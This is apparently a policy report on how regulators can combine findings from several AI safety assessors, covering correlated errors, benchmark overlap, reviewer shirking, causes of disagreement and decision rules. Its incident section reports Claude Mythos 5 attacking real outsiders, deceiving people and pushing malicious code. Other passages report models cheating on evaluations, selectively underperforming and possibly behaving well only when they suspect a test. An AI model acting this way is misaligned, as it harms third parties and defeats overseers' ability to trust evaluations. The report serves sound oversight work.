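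The evidence that AI assessors share errors is therefore indirect, and some of it comes from who they are and who pays them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports developers publish about their models, to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared across developers, and some had funding from developers they helped to evaluate. Funding for the evaluations came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

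The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. A common funder is a reason to suspect common errors, because funders choose which risks and methods to support, but it does not prove them. A new assessor would also be hard to find quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a field with a few specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies, which mostly test models' capabilities.

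Repeating one another's tests would help assessors discover which errors they share, but developers do not always promise to allow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no explicit commitment in OpenAI's framework to have outsiders replicate its evaluations. OpenAI does promise to work with outside evaluators if it decides a release warrants deeper testing.

### Eight tests that measure about three things

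Assessors can also duplicate one another unintentionally, by running tests that have different names but measure the same thing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for this overlap in eight widely varying safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The four researchers, two of whom work at AISI, collected answers from 192 models to about 5,000 questions. They then used the 134 models with complete scores to look for a few underlying traits that would explain why results on different benchmarks rise and fall together.

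Three traits, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models on eight benchmarks. The benchmarks therefore overlapped in what they measured. A single trait explained only 47%, so one overall "safety score" would lose a good deal of information.

Models' results on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so results on one account for about 79% of the variation in results on the other. If one assessor has run HarmBench, a second who runs SORRY-Bench will mostly learn what the first already knew.

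The benchmarks' labels predicted this overlap poorly. Five of the eight test whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet they fell into three groups. One of the five, Do-Not-Answer, fell into the same group as a test of truthfulness.

The most useful benchmark to pair with HarmBench may be one on which the same models do badly. Models that scored well on HarmBench tended to score poorly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that merely look harmful. An assessor who ran only HarmBench could give top marks to a model that refuses almost everything, but a second assessor who ran OR-Bench-Hard would notice the excessive refusals.

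None of this measures *r* directly. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench may agree because both are accurate, in which case a second assessor who uses the other benchmark at least confirms the first result. But if they share a flaw, their agreement will make a wrong result look more certain.

### When each overseer counts on the other

The analysis so far assumes that each assessor's skill is fixed. In practice, the first overseer may work less hard when they know that a second is also checking.

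In a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that posting more guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. American experts had urged the government to add guards after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sagan argued that guards might shirk because they relied on their colleagues, and that each new guard would raise the chance that one of them was secretly helping the attackers. Managers who felt well protected might also take more risks.

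Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the conclusion depends on the amount of shirking assumed. In Sagan's illustration, a guard working alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so with six guards each one's effectiveness is zero. Bunn tried two milder assumptions, in which each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or by 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption, if the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently.

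| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in all three columns. The disagreement is about the third guard and beyond, and Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which column was closest to the truth. He considered Sagan's version less plausible because people experienced in protecting such sites often employ many guards. Extra guards can also make each guard more effective, because guards who might run away if they expected to lose may fight if they have enough colleagues. A larger force also makes it possible to require that nobody does a critical job alone. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated adding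 guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

Experiments on inspection are closer to what AI assessors do. Cymek (2024, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*) asked volunteers to search images for rare targets, a task modelled on reading mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other.

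In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. Neither inspector put in less effort, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone, but also raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, the second inspector could see the first one's marks and spent significantly less time searching, but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

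Earlier studies that Cymek reviews were less encouraging. In two aviation studies, pairs of people noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In another experiment, people checking a document after a very reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but they did not slacken when the colleague was unreliable. This is awkward for AI oversight because a second assessor will be most tempted to skim the work of an assessor with a strong reputation.

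These were mostly laboratory volunteers with little at stake, whereas a professional evaluator has a reputation to protect. Still, as a simple precaution, a regulator could have each assessor submit its findings before seeing anyone else's. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets the auditor read the verifier's reports before reaching its own view. Publishing each assessor's findings under its own name should also help, since people slack off most when nobody can tell who did what.

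Overseers can also hold back effort for strategic reasons. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) uses game theory to model a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies choose how hard to work and may have different goals from the leader's. Duplication can help the leader when no agency shares the leader's goals, but it helps less when even one agency nearly does. Several agencies may then do worse than one, because each is tempted to leave the work to the others.

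For AI, this suggests that a government with one competent, well-motivated institute should be cautious about giving a second body the same job. The case for several assessors is stronger if every available one favours the developer. Ting also found that a leader may not need duplication if the job can be taken away from an agency that performs badly. The power to revoke a verifier's licence, as in the FRONTIER Act, might therefore provide some of the benefit of a second verifier, provided officials are willing to use it.

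### What another assessor costs

A second assessor takes more money and time. AISI's fullest tests already take several weeks, so if a second institute began the same work only after AISI finished, a release could be delayed by months. Having both assessors work at the same time avoids most of the delay and stops one from relying on the other's results, but the developer has to support two teams at once.

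Some duplication could be much cheaper. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, each chosen according to the model's previous answers, were enough to reproduce its score on several of the benchmarks they tested, cutting the cost of running those benchmarks by 97–99%. A second assessor could use such short tests to check a published score and spend the rest of its budget on something new. The saving applies only to question-and-answer tests, not to laboratory trials with human volunteers.

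The need for skilled people is harder to reduce. If a new assessor recruits its staff from an existing one, there are more assessors but no more expertise. Rapid growth may also lower standards. Bunn cites evidence that, after regulators ordered tighter security at American nuclear plants following the 2001 attacks, some operators made existing guards work longer hours and skimped on vetting and training.

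Every assessor with deep access is also another route by which a model could leak. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out seven kinds of security risk:

- theft of the model itself
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen login credentials
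- access that continues after the evaluation should have ended

The framework came out of workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. But the risks are real, and the proposed precautions are mostly ordinary good practice, such as granting only the access a task needs and setting an end date for that access.

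Each additional assessor with deep access increases the security risk, because a breach at any one of them is enough to cause harm. Suppose each organisation with such access has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year. With one organisation the risk is 2%, and with five it is nearly 10%, if the breaches are independent. The real probabilities are unknown, and Hurel and colleagues' severity ratings are expert judgments. The danger also depends heavily on the kind of access. Someone who can only send a model questions and read its answers ("black-box" access) can do much less damage than someone who can copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

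### Choosing assessors who differ

A mediocre second assessor that tends to miss different dangers from the first can be more useful than a good one that tends to miss the same ones. Suppose the first assessor misses one danger in five. If the second is equally good but the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss a danger 12% of the time. If the second misses twice as many dangers but its misses are independent of the first's, both miss a danger only 8% of the time. The weaker assessor may also raise more false alarms, so a regulator would want to consider its past accuracy too.

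Methods are the easiest thing to vary between assessors. One assessor can count a model's safe answers while another looks for suspicious patterns in them, such as failing easy questions but passing hard ones, which is odd even if the total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried the second approach on models they had instructed to act with extra caution during a test, sometimes only on certain questions. Their method caught at least 80% of the models that changed their behaviour selectively, while also flagging 10% of normal ones. Models that were extra cautious on every question had to be compared with their own past results instead. All these models were following simple instructions, and one that had learned to deceive its testers might be harder to catch.

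Differences in access may matter even more. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have not let the evaluators see developers' live internal systems. Ten assessors who can only query a model all miss the company's internal monitoring, which one assessor inside the company could examine. Deep access also creates most of the security risk, so it might be sensible to have one or two assessors inside the company and more testing the model from outside.

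Funders and staff are harder to vary in a small field. A government institute and a privately funded non-profit at least have different funders, although they may hire from the same few research groups. Organisations also lend each other staff, as when Redwood Research supplied one member of METR's team for the Hugging Face investigation. That probably made the team better, but it would have made a later review by Redwood less independent than it appeared.

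## Why assessors of the same model disagree

Assessors who work differently catch more dangers between them, but they also disagree more often. An official who receives a pass from one and a fail from another should find out why before choosing between them. Four questions usually locate the cause:

1. Did the assessors examine the same version of the model, with the same safeguards switched on?
2. Did they ask the same question about it (scope)?
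3. Did they measure the answer in the same way, with similar tools, budgets, prompts and access?
4. Did they apply the same threshold for what is acceptable?

Suppose Institute X reports that a model is too dangerous to release because of its knowledge of virology, and Institute Y reports that it is safe. X may have tested the model without the filters that block dangerous answers, while Y tested the public version. X may have looked for what a determined user could extract, and Y only for what ordinary users would come across. Or X may have spent a month on the tests and Y a week. Even if they tested the same way and both put the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand, they may disagree because only X considers that risk too high.

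The early questions take the least work to answer. Confirming the version may take one email, and comparing the scope means reading both reports, but matching the measurements could take weeks of new tests. The threshold comes last because only disagreements about it are about values. Officials who start with the threshold may debate how much risk society should accept when the assessors disagree only because one laboratory tested an older version of the model.

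A difference between two assessments may not be the cause of the disagreement. To check, the institutes should remove the difference, for instance by testing the same version of the model, and see whether their findings converge. Disagreements often have several causes.

### What divides sustainability ratings

There seem to be no figures for how often each cause explains disagreements between AI assessors. Economists have produced such figures for the firms that rate companies' environmental, social and governance records for investors choosing shares. These raters often disagree about the same company. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six of them and found that the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71.

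The economists sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying. They then calculated how much of the disagreement came from each of three sources:

| Source | Share of the disagreement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits from workers |
| Scope | 38% | One rater counts lobbying, another ignores it |
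| Weight | 6% | Both count lobbying and labour practices, but one cares more about lobbying |

Differences in weight come closest to a dispute about values, and they contributed least to the disagreement. Some of the disagreement over scope may also reflect values, since leaving lobbying out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. But even if all of it did, measurement would still account for more than half. AI assessors may differ from sustainability raters, so the percentages will not carry over exactly, but they are still a good reason to check the measurements before concluding that two assessors want different things.

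Berg and his colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a rater that thought well of a company overall tended to give it better marks in individual categories. An assessor who is impressed by an AI developer's security team might likewise be generous about its other precautions. Having a different person score each area would reduce this problem.

### Hazard and risk in the glyphosate dispute

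In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans".

IARC and EFSA disagree partly because they have different jobs. IARC judges hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure. It does not estimate how likely people are to get cancer from the amounts they encounter. EFSA also has to judge risk, which depends on exposure, because it advises the European Union on which pesticides to allow and how much residue people can safely eat.

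The distinction between hazard and risk explains only part of the dispute, because EFSA's statement was also about hazard. IARC considered studies of commercial weedkillers, which mix glyphosate with other chemicals, while EFSA assessed glyphosate alone. IARC used only publicly available research, whereas EFSA also used unpublished studies from manufacturers. The agencies also interpreted some of the same animal experiments differently. The dispute therefore involved version, scope and measurement.

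AI assessors can talk past one another in the same way. One may find that a model without safeguards could help a novice do dangerous biology, while another finds that the public version, with its filters and monitoring, is unlikely to do so. Both may be right, and a regulator needs both findings, because the hazard finding matters if someone steals the model or gets around its filters, and the risk finding matters for everyday use.

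### How the set-up changes a score

Much of a model's performance depends on the software around it, which OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls the "harness". The harness gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it try again after a mistake. Some harnesses use "compaction", which replaces the record of a long session with a summary so that the model can continue. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks with compaction than without it, so an assessor whose harness lacked this feature would have reported lower performance from the same model.

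Assessors may also give the model different budgets, usually counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When AISI raised the budget for its simulated network attacks from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. Two assessors with different budgets could therefore each report an accurate score without finding the most that the model can do.

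As with GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate for the older GPT-5.4 depended heavily on how it scored cheating. The model's estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that involved cheating. Scores can also be too high because a model saw the answers in training, or too low because it refused some tasks, deliberately performed badly or faced a task that nobody could solve.

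The best set-up depends on what the assessor wants to know. To find out how dangerous a model could be, OpenAI recommends the strongest set-up that a capable user might reasonably build. To compare two models, it recommends giving both the same tasks, scoring and budget, even though a standard harness may understate what they can do. If one assessor reports a high score from a customised harness and another reports a low score from a standard one, they may therefore disagree partly because they were trying to find out different things.

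OpenAI has an interest in these choices. It suggests its own coding tool, Codex, as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies, and using Codex might favour OpenAI's models. But it also advises publishing the harness, budget and checks alongside each score, which would help readers notice such a bias.

Two findings about cheating show why those details matter. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI caught Sol cheating in 12.6% of runs and the older GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. The two findings are compatible because METR and AISI used different tasks, and because chance alone could easily produce AISI's gap of 1.5 percentage points with 475 runs for each model. AISI used only cyber tasks, and counted any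 shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have set up joint tests partly to find such differences in method. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together AI safety institutes and similar public bodies. It had run three joint exercises by July 2025.

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise that tested how well two models follow safety rules in ten languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The teams gave both models translations of the same prompts, and both people and an AI model graded the answers. The language, translators and human graders varied between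 teams. A model might therefore have seemed less safe in one language because its safeguards were weaker in that language, the translation was poor or the grader was stricter.

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the purpose as aligning the participants' testing methods, so the exercise was more useful for comparing methods than for ranking models.

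Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) note that human and automated graders can reach inconsistent results because they have different opinions about a task and its context. Suppose an agent emails a customer's phone number to a colleague. One grader may see a leak of private data, while another sees an agent doing its job. Before they start, the graders need a rule about who may see the number. Running the test more times would not settle their disagreement.

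Institutes that adopt a common method can compare results more easily, but they may also start to make the same mistakes. It might be best for them to run a small set of identical tests, to reveal differences between laboratories, and otherwise keep their own methods.

### How big a leap was Claude Mythos Preview?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected organisations, which would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The company said the model showed "a leap" in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

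UK AISI also found an improvement, but described it more cautiously. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" when cyber performance was already improving rapidly. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks and was the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thought would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

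Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measured how well models exploit known weaknesses. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview had made a large practical difference to finding weaknesses.

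Part of the dispute arose because two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed the company network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

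However, ten attempts per version is a small sample. On the first network, the two versions together succeeded in nine of twenty attempts. If they were equally capable, chance would still produce a split of six to three, or a more uneven one, about 37% of the time. The success on the second network makes a real improvement more likely, and Epoch AI cites several other tests as evidence of improvement.

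The organisations also asked different questions. Anthropic's claim covered both finding and exploiting weaknesses. UK AISI's network test measured whether the model could carry out a complete attack. Epoch AI assessed finding and exploiting separately, and asked how far ahead of the trend the model was. The answer depends on which trend is used. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview beat both trends, but its lead looks larger against the older one.

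Most of the remaining disagreement came from how the models were measured. Several of the tests on which GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview were too easy to separate them, because both scored near the maximum. Harder tests later showed a clear gap in the models' ability to exploit weaknesses.

Nobody had an equally good test of how well Mythos Preview finds software flaws. In April, 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the increase might reflect more searching, not only a better model. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A fairer test would give an older model the same budget and code.

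The disagreement had little to do with the threshold for withholding a model. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous for general release. AISI did not rule on that decision in its published evaluation. Epoch AI thought that making such models widely available would probably force software companies to fix flaws much faster, but it set no level at which a developer should withhold a model.

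All three agreed that Mythos Preview was considerably better at exploiting weaknesses. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because Epoch AI did not run the tests itself and its index included scores from both AISI and Anthropic.

### Two analyses of the same incident

UK AISI and Anthropic had a more difficult disagreement after one of AISI's tests of models' cyber abilities went wrong in July 2026. The models had internet access, and some safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and deceived people in the process. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

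The published counts of unauthorised actions in the UK AISI cybertesting incident differ because AISI's covers all seven models it tested, while Anthropic's covers only Mythos 5. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports them in nine of 43 runs.

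Both organisations published longer analyses on October 23. Each described the other's work as independent, and they did use different methods. But AISI's full analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), states that the two groups shared and discussed their findings. Some researchers on each side read the same unredacted records. This cooperation ruled out many possible causes of disagreement, but it also made their agreement weaker evidence.

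They agreed that Mythos 5 behaved worst among the models they compared and that newer Claude models did much better. AISI also concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", tending to decide on poor evidence that its target was part of the simulation, which allowed it to continue. Anthropic had found a similar bias when it examined separate incidents in September. However, it acknowledged that the instructions in those tests had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

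AISI supported its conclusion by replaying the incident in a simulation and adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real, unrelated person. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run, even with all 16. When AISI also added an instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when AISI asked it directly, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person.

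AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why the newer models behaved better. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI thought the newer models might simply have been better at recognising a test. Its researchers ran 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models considered this much more often.

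AISI and Anthropic disagreed because good behaviour is hard to measure. A model that has learned to behave well can get the same score as one that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Access also mattered, because AISI lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained its models. Anthropic had that information, but it also had a commercial reason to credit its training. Version and scope explain little, since both organisations were discussing the same improvement in the same models, and there is no sign that they disagreed about how much bad behaviour is acceptable.

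Their simulations also produced very different numbers. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI's figure was 0.3%, but the two assessments counted different kinds of outcome. An official who compared only the percentages might conclude that one organisation had made a serious mistake.

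AISI's own experiments show how easily a change of set-up can produce such gaps. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's 100 scenarios, but it frequently continued the attack in the replay of the July incident. The replay started with the attack already under way, and Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparing an attack as continuing it, whereas the result from the 100 scenarios covers only attempts at delivery. The wording of questions also mattered. Six of seven models gave answers that clashed with their behaviour when asked whether an attack would harm a real person, but only three clearly did when asked whether the target was real.

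AISI has also given the records to METR for an independent review. AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model, so it is useful for METR to check whether they interpreted Mythos 5's behaviour correctly. But assessors cannot learn from the July records why models released later behave better. To find out, they would need to test the newer models in situations the models do not recognise as tests, without putting real people at risk again.

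## Rules for turning several findings into one decision

Even after officials work out why two assessors disagree, they may still have a pass from one and a fail from the other. They need a decision rule, which turns several findings into one decision. The simplest rules count passes. A regulator could allow a release if at least one assessor passes the model (the one-approval rule), if most do (the majority rule), or only if all do (the unanimity rule, which gives every assessor a veto).

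Suppose three assessors examine every model. Each misses an unacceptable model with probability 0.2 and raises a false alarm on an acceptable one with probability 0.1, and their errors are independent.

Under the one-approval rule, an unacceptable model is blocked only if all three assessors catch it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The probability that it gets through is therefore 0.488. An acceptable model is blocked only if all three raise a false alarm, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

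Under the unanimity rule, an unacceptable model is approved only if all three assessors wrongly pass it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. But an acceptable model also needs all three to pass it, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the rule blocks 27.1% of acceptable models.

Under the majority rule, an unacceptable model passes if exactly two assessors miss it (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096) or all three do (0.008), for a total of 10.4%. An acceptable model fails if exactly two assessors raise a false alarm (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027) or all three do (0.001), for a total of 2.8%.

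| Rule | Unacceptable models that get through | Acceptable models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor alone | 20% | 10% |
| Three assessors, one approval | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| Three assessors, majority | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Three assessors, unanimity | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Only the majority rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single assessor, and it keeps improving as assessors are added. With five, it passes 5.8% of unacceptable models and fails 0.9% of acceptable ones. The other two rules each get worse on one kind of error as assessors are added. With five, the one-approval rule passes 67% of unacceptable models, and the unanimity rule fails 41% of acceptable ones. If the assessors tended to make the same mistakes, all these figures would be closer to those for one assessor.

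*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two kinds of organisation that correspond to the two extreme rules. In a "polyarchy", each of several units can approve a project on its own, so a project that one unit rejects may still be approved by another. In a "hierarchy", every level must approve the project. A polyarchy therefore accepts more projects than a hierarchy, both good and bad.

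A hierarchy can save some work because later assessors do not have to examine a model that an earlier assessor has rejected. If one model in ten is unacceptable, three assessors working in sequence under the unanimity rule would do about 2.6 assessments per model instead of three, though each release would take longer.

### Choosing an assessor amounts to the one-approval rule

A law may require only one assessment and let the developer choose who does it. If the developer chose at random among the three assessors and had to accept the result, an unacceptable model would pass 20% of the time. But a developer can often predict which assessor will be favourable, and it may be free to try another if the first one fails the model. A developer that predicts perfectly, or can keep trying, can release the model whenever at least one of the three would pass it. For an unacceptable model, that happens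 48.8% of the time, the same as under the one-approval rule.

Honest mistakes are enough to cause this, even if no assessor is corrupt or unusually lenient, and the problem grows with the number of assessors available. With ten to choose from, at least one would wrongly pass an unacceptable model 89% of the time. A government that licenses more verifiers to encourage competition may therefore weaken its standard, unless a fail from one verifier still counts after the developer moves to another.

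### How costly a miss has to be

The three rules lead to different decisions only when the assessors disagree, so the choice between them depends on how dangerous a model with a split verdict is likely to be.

Suppose one model in ten is unacceptable. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are unacceptable, and about 9.6 of those get two passes and one fail. Of the 900 acceptable models, about 219 get the same verdicts. A model with two passes and one fail is therefore unacceptable about 4% of the time (9.6 out of 228). The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

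| Verdicts | Chance that the model is unacceptable | Rules that allow its release |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes | 0.1% | All three |
| Two passes, one fail | 4% | Majority, one approval |
| One pass, two fails | 61% | One approval |
| Three fails | 98% | None |

The unanimity rule blocks the models in the second row. For each miss it prevents there, it causes about 23 false alarms, so it is better than the majority rule only if a miss is more than about 23 times as harmful as a false alarm. The one-approval rule is best only if a miss does less than about two-thirds as much harm as a false alarm. The majority rule is best between those two thresholds.

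These thresholds depend heavily on how common unacceptable models are. If only one model in 100 is unacceptable, a miss has to be about 250 times as harmful as a false alarm before unanimity is worthwhile. The thresholds also depend on how accurate the assessors are, and nobody seems to have measured the error rates of real AI assessors.

A regulator can still use this reasoning without exact numbers. A model that might help someone start a pandemic could easily do more than 250 times as much harm as a delayed release, which supports requiring unanimity on that question. A majority would be enough for a model that sometimes gives rude answers, because the harm could not be that large. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) similarly treated the level of agreement a committee requires as something to optimise, weighing the benefit of more evaluation against its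 cost.

### The case against giving every body a veto

Each added veto blocks more acceptable models, even if every overseer is honest and competent. In the example, three vetoes block 27% of acceptable models and ten block 65%, and a developer that sells worldwide could easily face ten. Giving every overseer a veto is still appealing, because most people would probably accept many false alarms to prevent one catastrophe.

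Vetoes also let one bad overseer outweigh any number of good ones. If nine institutes test a model thoroughly and pass it, a tenth can still block it because of a badly designed test. An overseer with a veto can also demand things that have little to do with safety, such as a fee, a new local office or early access for its own government. The developer would have a strong reason to agree, since the other nine approvals have no effect without the tenth.

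Defenders of vetoes can reply that a false alarm is usually easier to undo than a miss. The developer can fix the model or return with better evidence, whereas a stolen or misused model may be impossible to recall. This is a good argument for temporary vetoes but a weaker one for permanent vetoes, because a long delay can also cause irreversible harm. For example, while a model that finds software flaws waits for approval, hospitals may suffer attacks it could have prevented.

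One compromise is to send a model with two passes and one fail to a fourth independent assessor and follow that assessor's verdict. In the example, 2.7% of unacceptable models would then get through and 5.2% of acceptable ones would fail. About a quarter of acceptable models would need the extra assessment. This works only if the developer does not choose the fourth assessor. If the developer can find one certain to pass the model, the outcome is the same as under the majority rule, and 10.4% of unacceptable models get through.

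### What happened when companies could buy a tie-breaker

Financial rule-makers have long had to combine opinions from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. The three largest are Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The borrower usually pays for the rating, much as a developer would usually pay its verifier.

Banks must hold more capital against riskier loans and bonds. In countries that let banks use external ratings to measure this risk, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach* sets out how to combine them. If there is one rating, the bank uses it; if there are two, it uses the worse one; and if there are three or more, it uses the second-best.

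A third rating can lower the capital a bank must hold against a bond but can't raise it. Suppose two agencies' ratings give the bond risk weights of 50% and 100%. The bank must use the higher one, 100%. If a third agency's rating gives 20%, the bank uses the second-lowest of the three, 50%, and can hold less capital. If the third rating gives 150%, the second-lowest is still 100%, so the capital requirement doesn't change.

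The second-best rule also becomes more lenient as the number of opinions grows, because two good ones are always enough. In the AI assessor example, it would let through 4% of unacceptable models with two assessors, 10.4% with three and 26% with five. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision limits this problem by requiring banks to use their chosen agencies consistently and forbidding them to "cherry-pick" ratings.

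Companies that publish bond indices need a similar rule to decide which bonds are safe enough to include. For its corporate bond indices, MSCI (2025) uses the lower rating when a bond has two and the middle rating when it has three. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P U.S. Issued Corporate Bond Index Methodology* (2013) is stricter and uses the lowest of the three. Any one agency can therefore keep a bond out of the investment-grade index, which is for bonds with a relatively low risk of default.

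The European Central Bank lends to commercial banks in exchange for collateral, and it long applied the one-approval rule to most kinds of collateral by using the best available rating. The ECB (2025) announced that it would switch to the second-best rating for private-sector assets, starting no earlier than August 2026. It kept the best-rating rule for euro-area public debt, saying that it already examines those assets more closely. A lenient rule is less dangerous if the decision-maker also does its own checking.

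*Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2012), a study of American corporate bonds between 2000 and 2008, provides the best evidence on how borrowers respond to such rules. Moody's and S&P rated nearly all the large bonds, and Fitch was usually the optional third agency. Most institutions used the worse of two ratings or the middle one of three, so if Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, it counted as junk unless Fitch rated it investment grade.

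Bonds in that position were about twice as likely as others to get a Fitch rating. If Fitch rated the bond investment grade, its yield spread over government bonds was about 0.41 percentage points lower than if Fitch rated it junk. On $500 million of new borrowing, that would save about $2 million a year in interest. Away from the investment-grade line, a new Fitch rating had no clear effect on yields.

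Bongaerts and colleagues found that Fitch's ratings did not significantly improve predictions of default for anyone who already had a rating from Moody's or S&P. They concluded that companies bought this third rating mainly for its regulatory effect. There were also signs that companies shopped for favourable ratings. When Moody's and S&P disagreed, a new Fitch rating improved the bond's official rating about 65% of the time, and about 85% of the time when it could lift the bond to investment grade.

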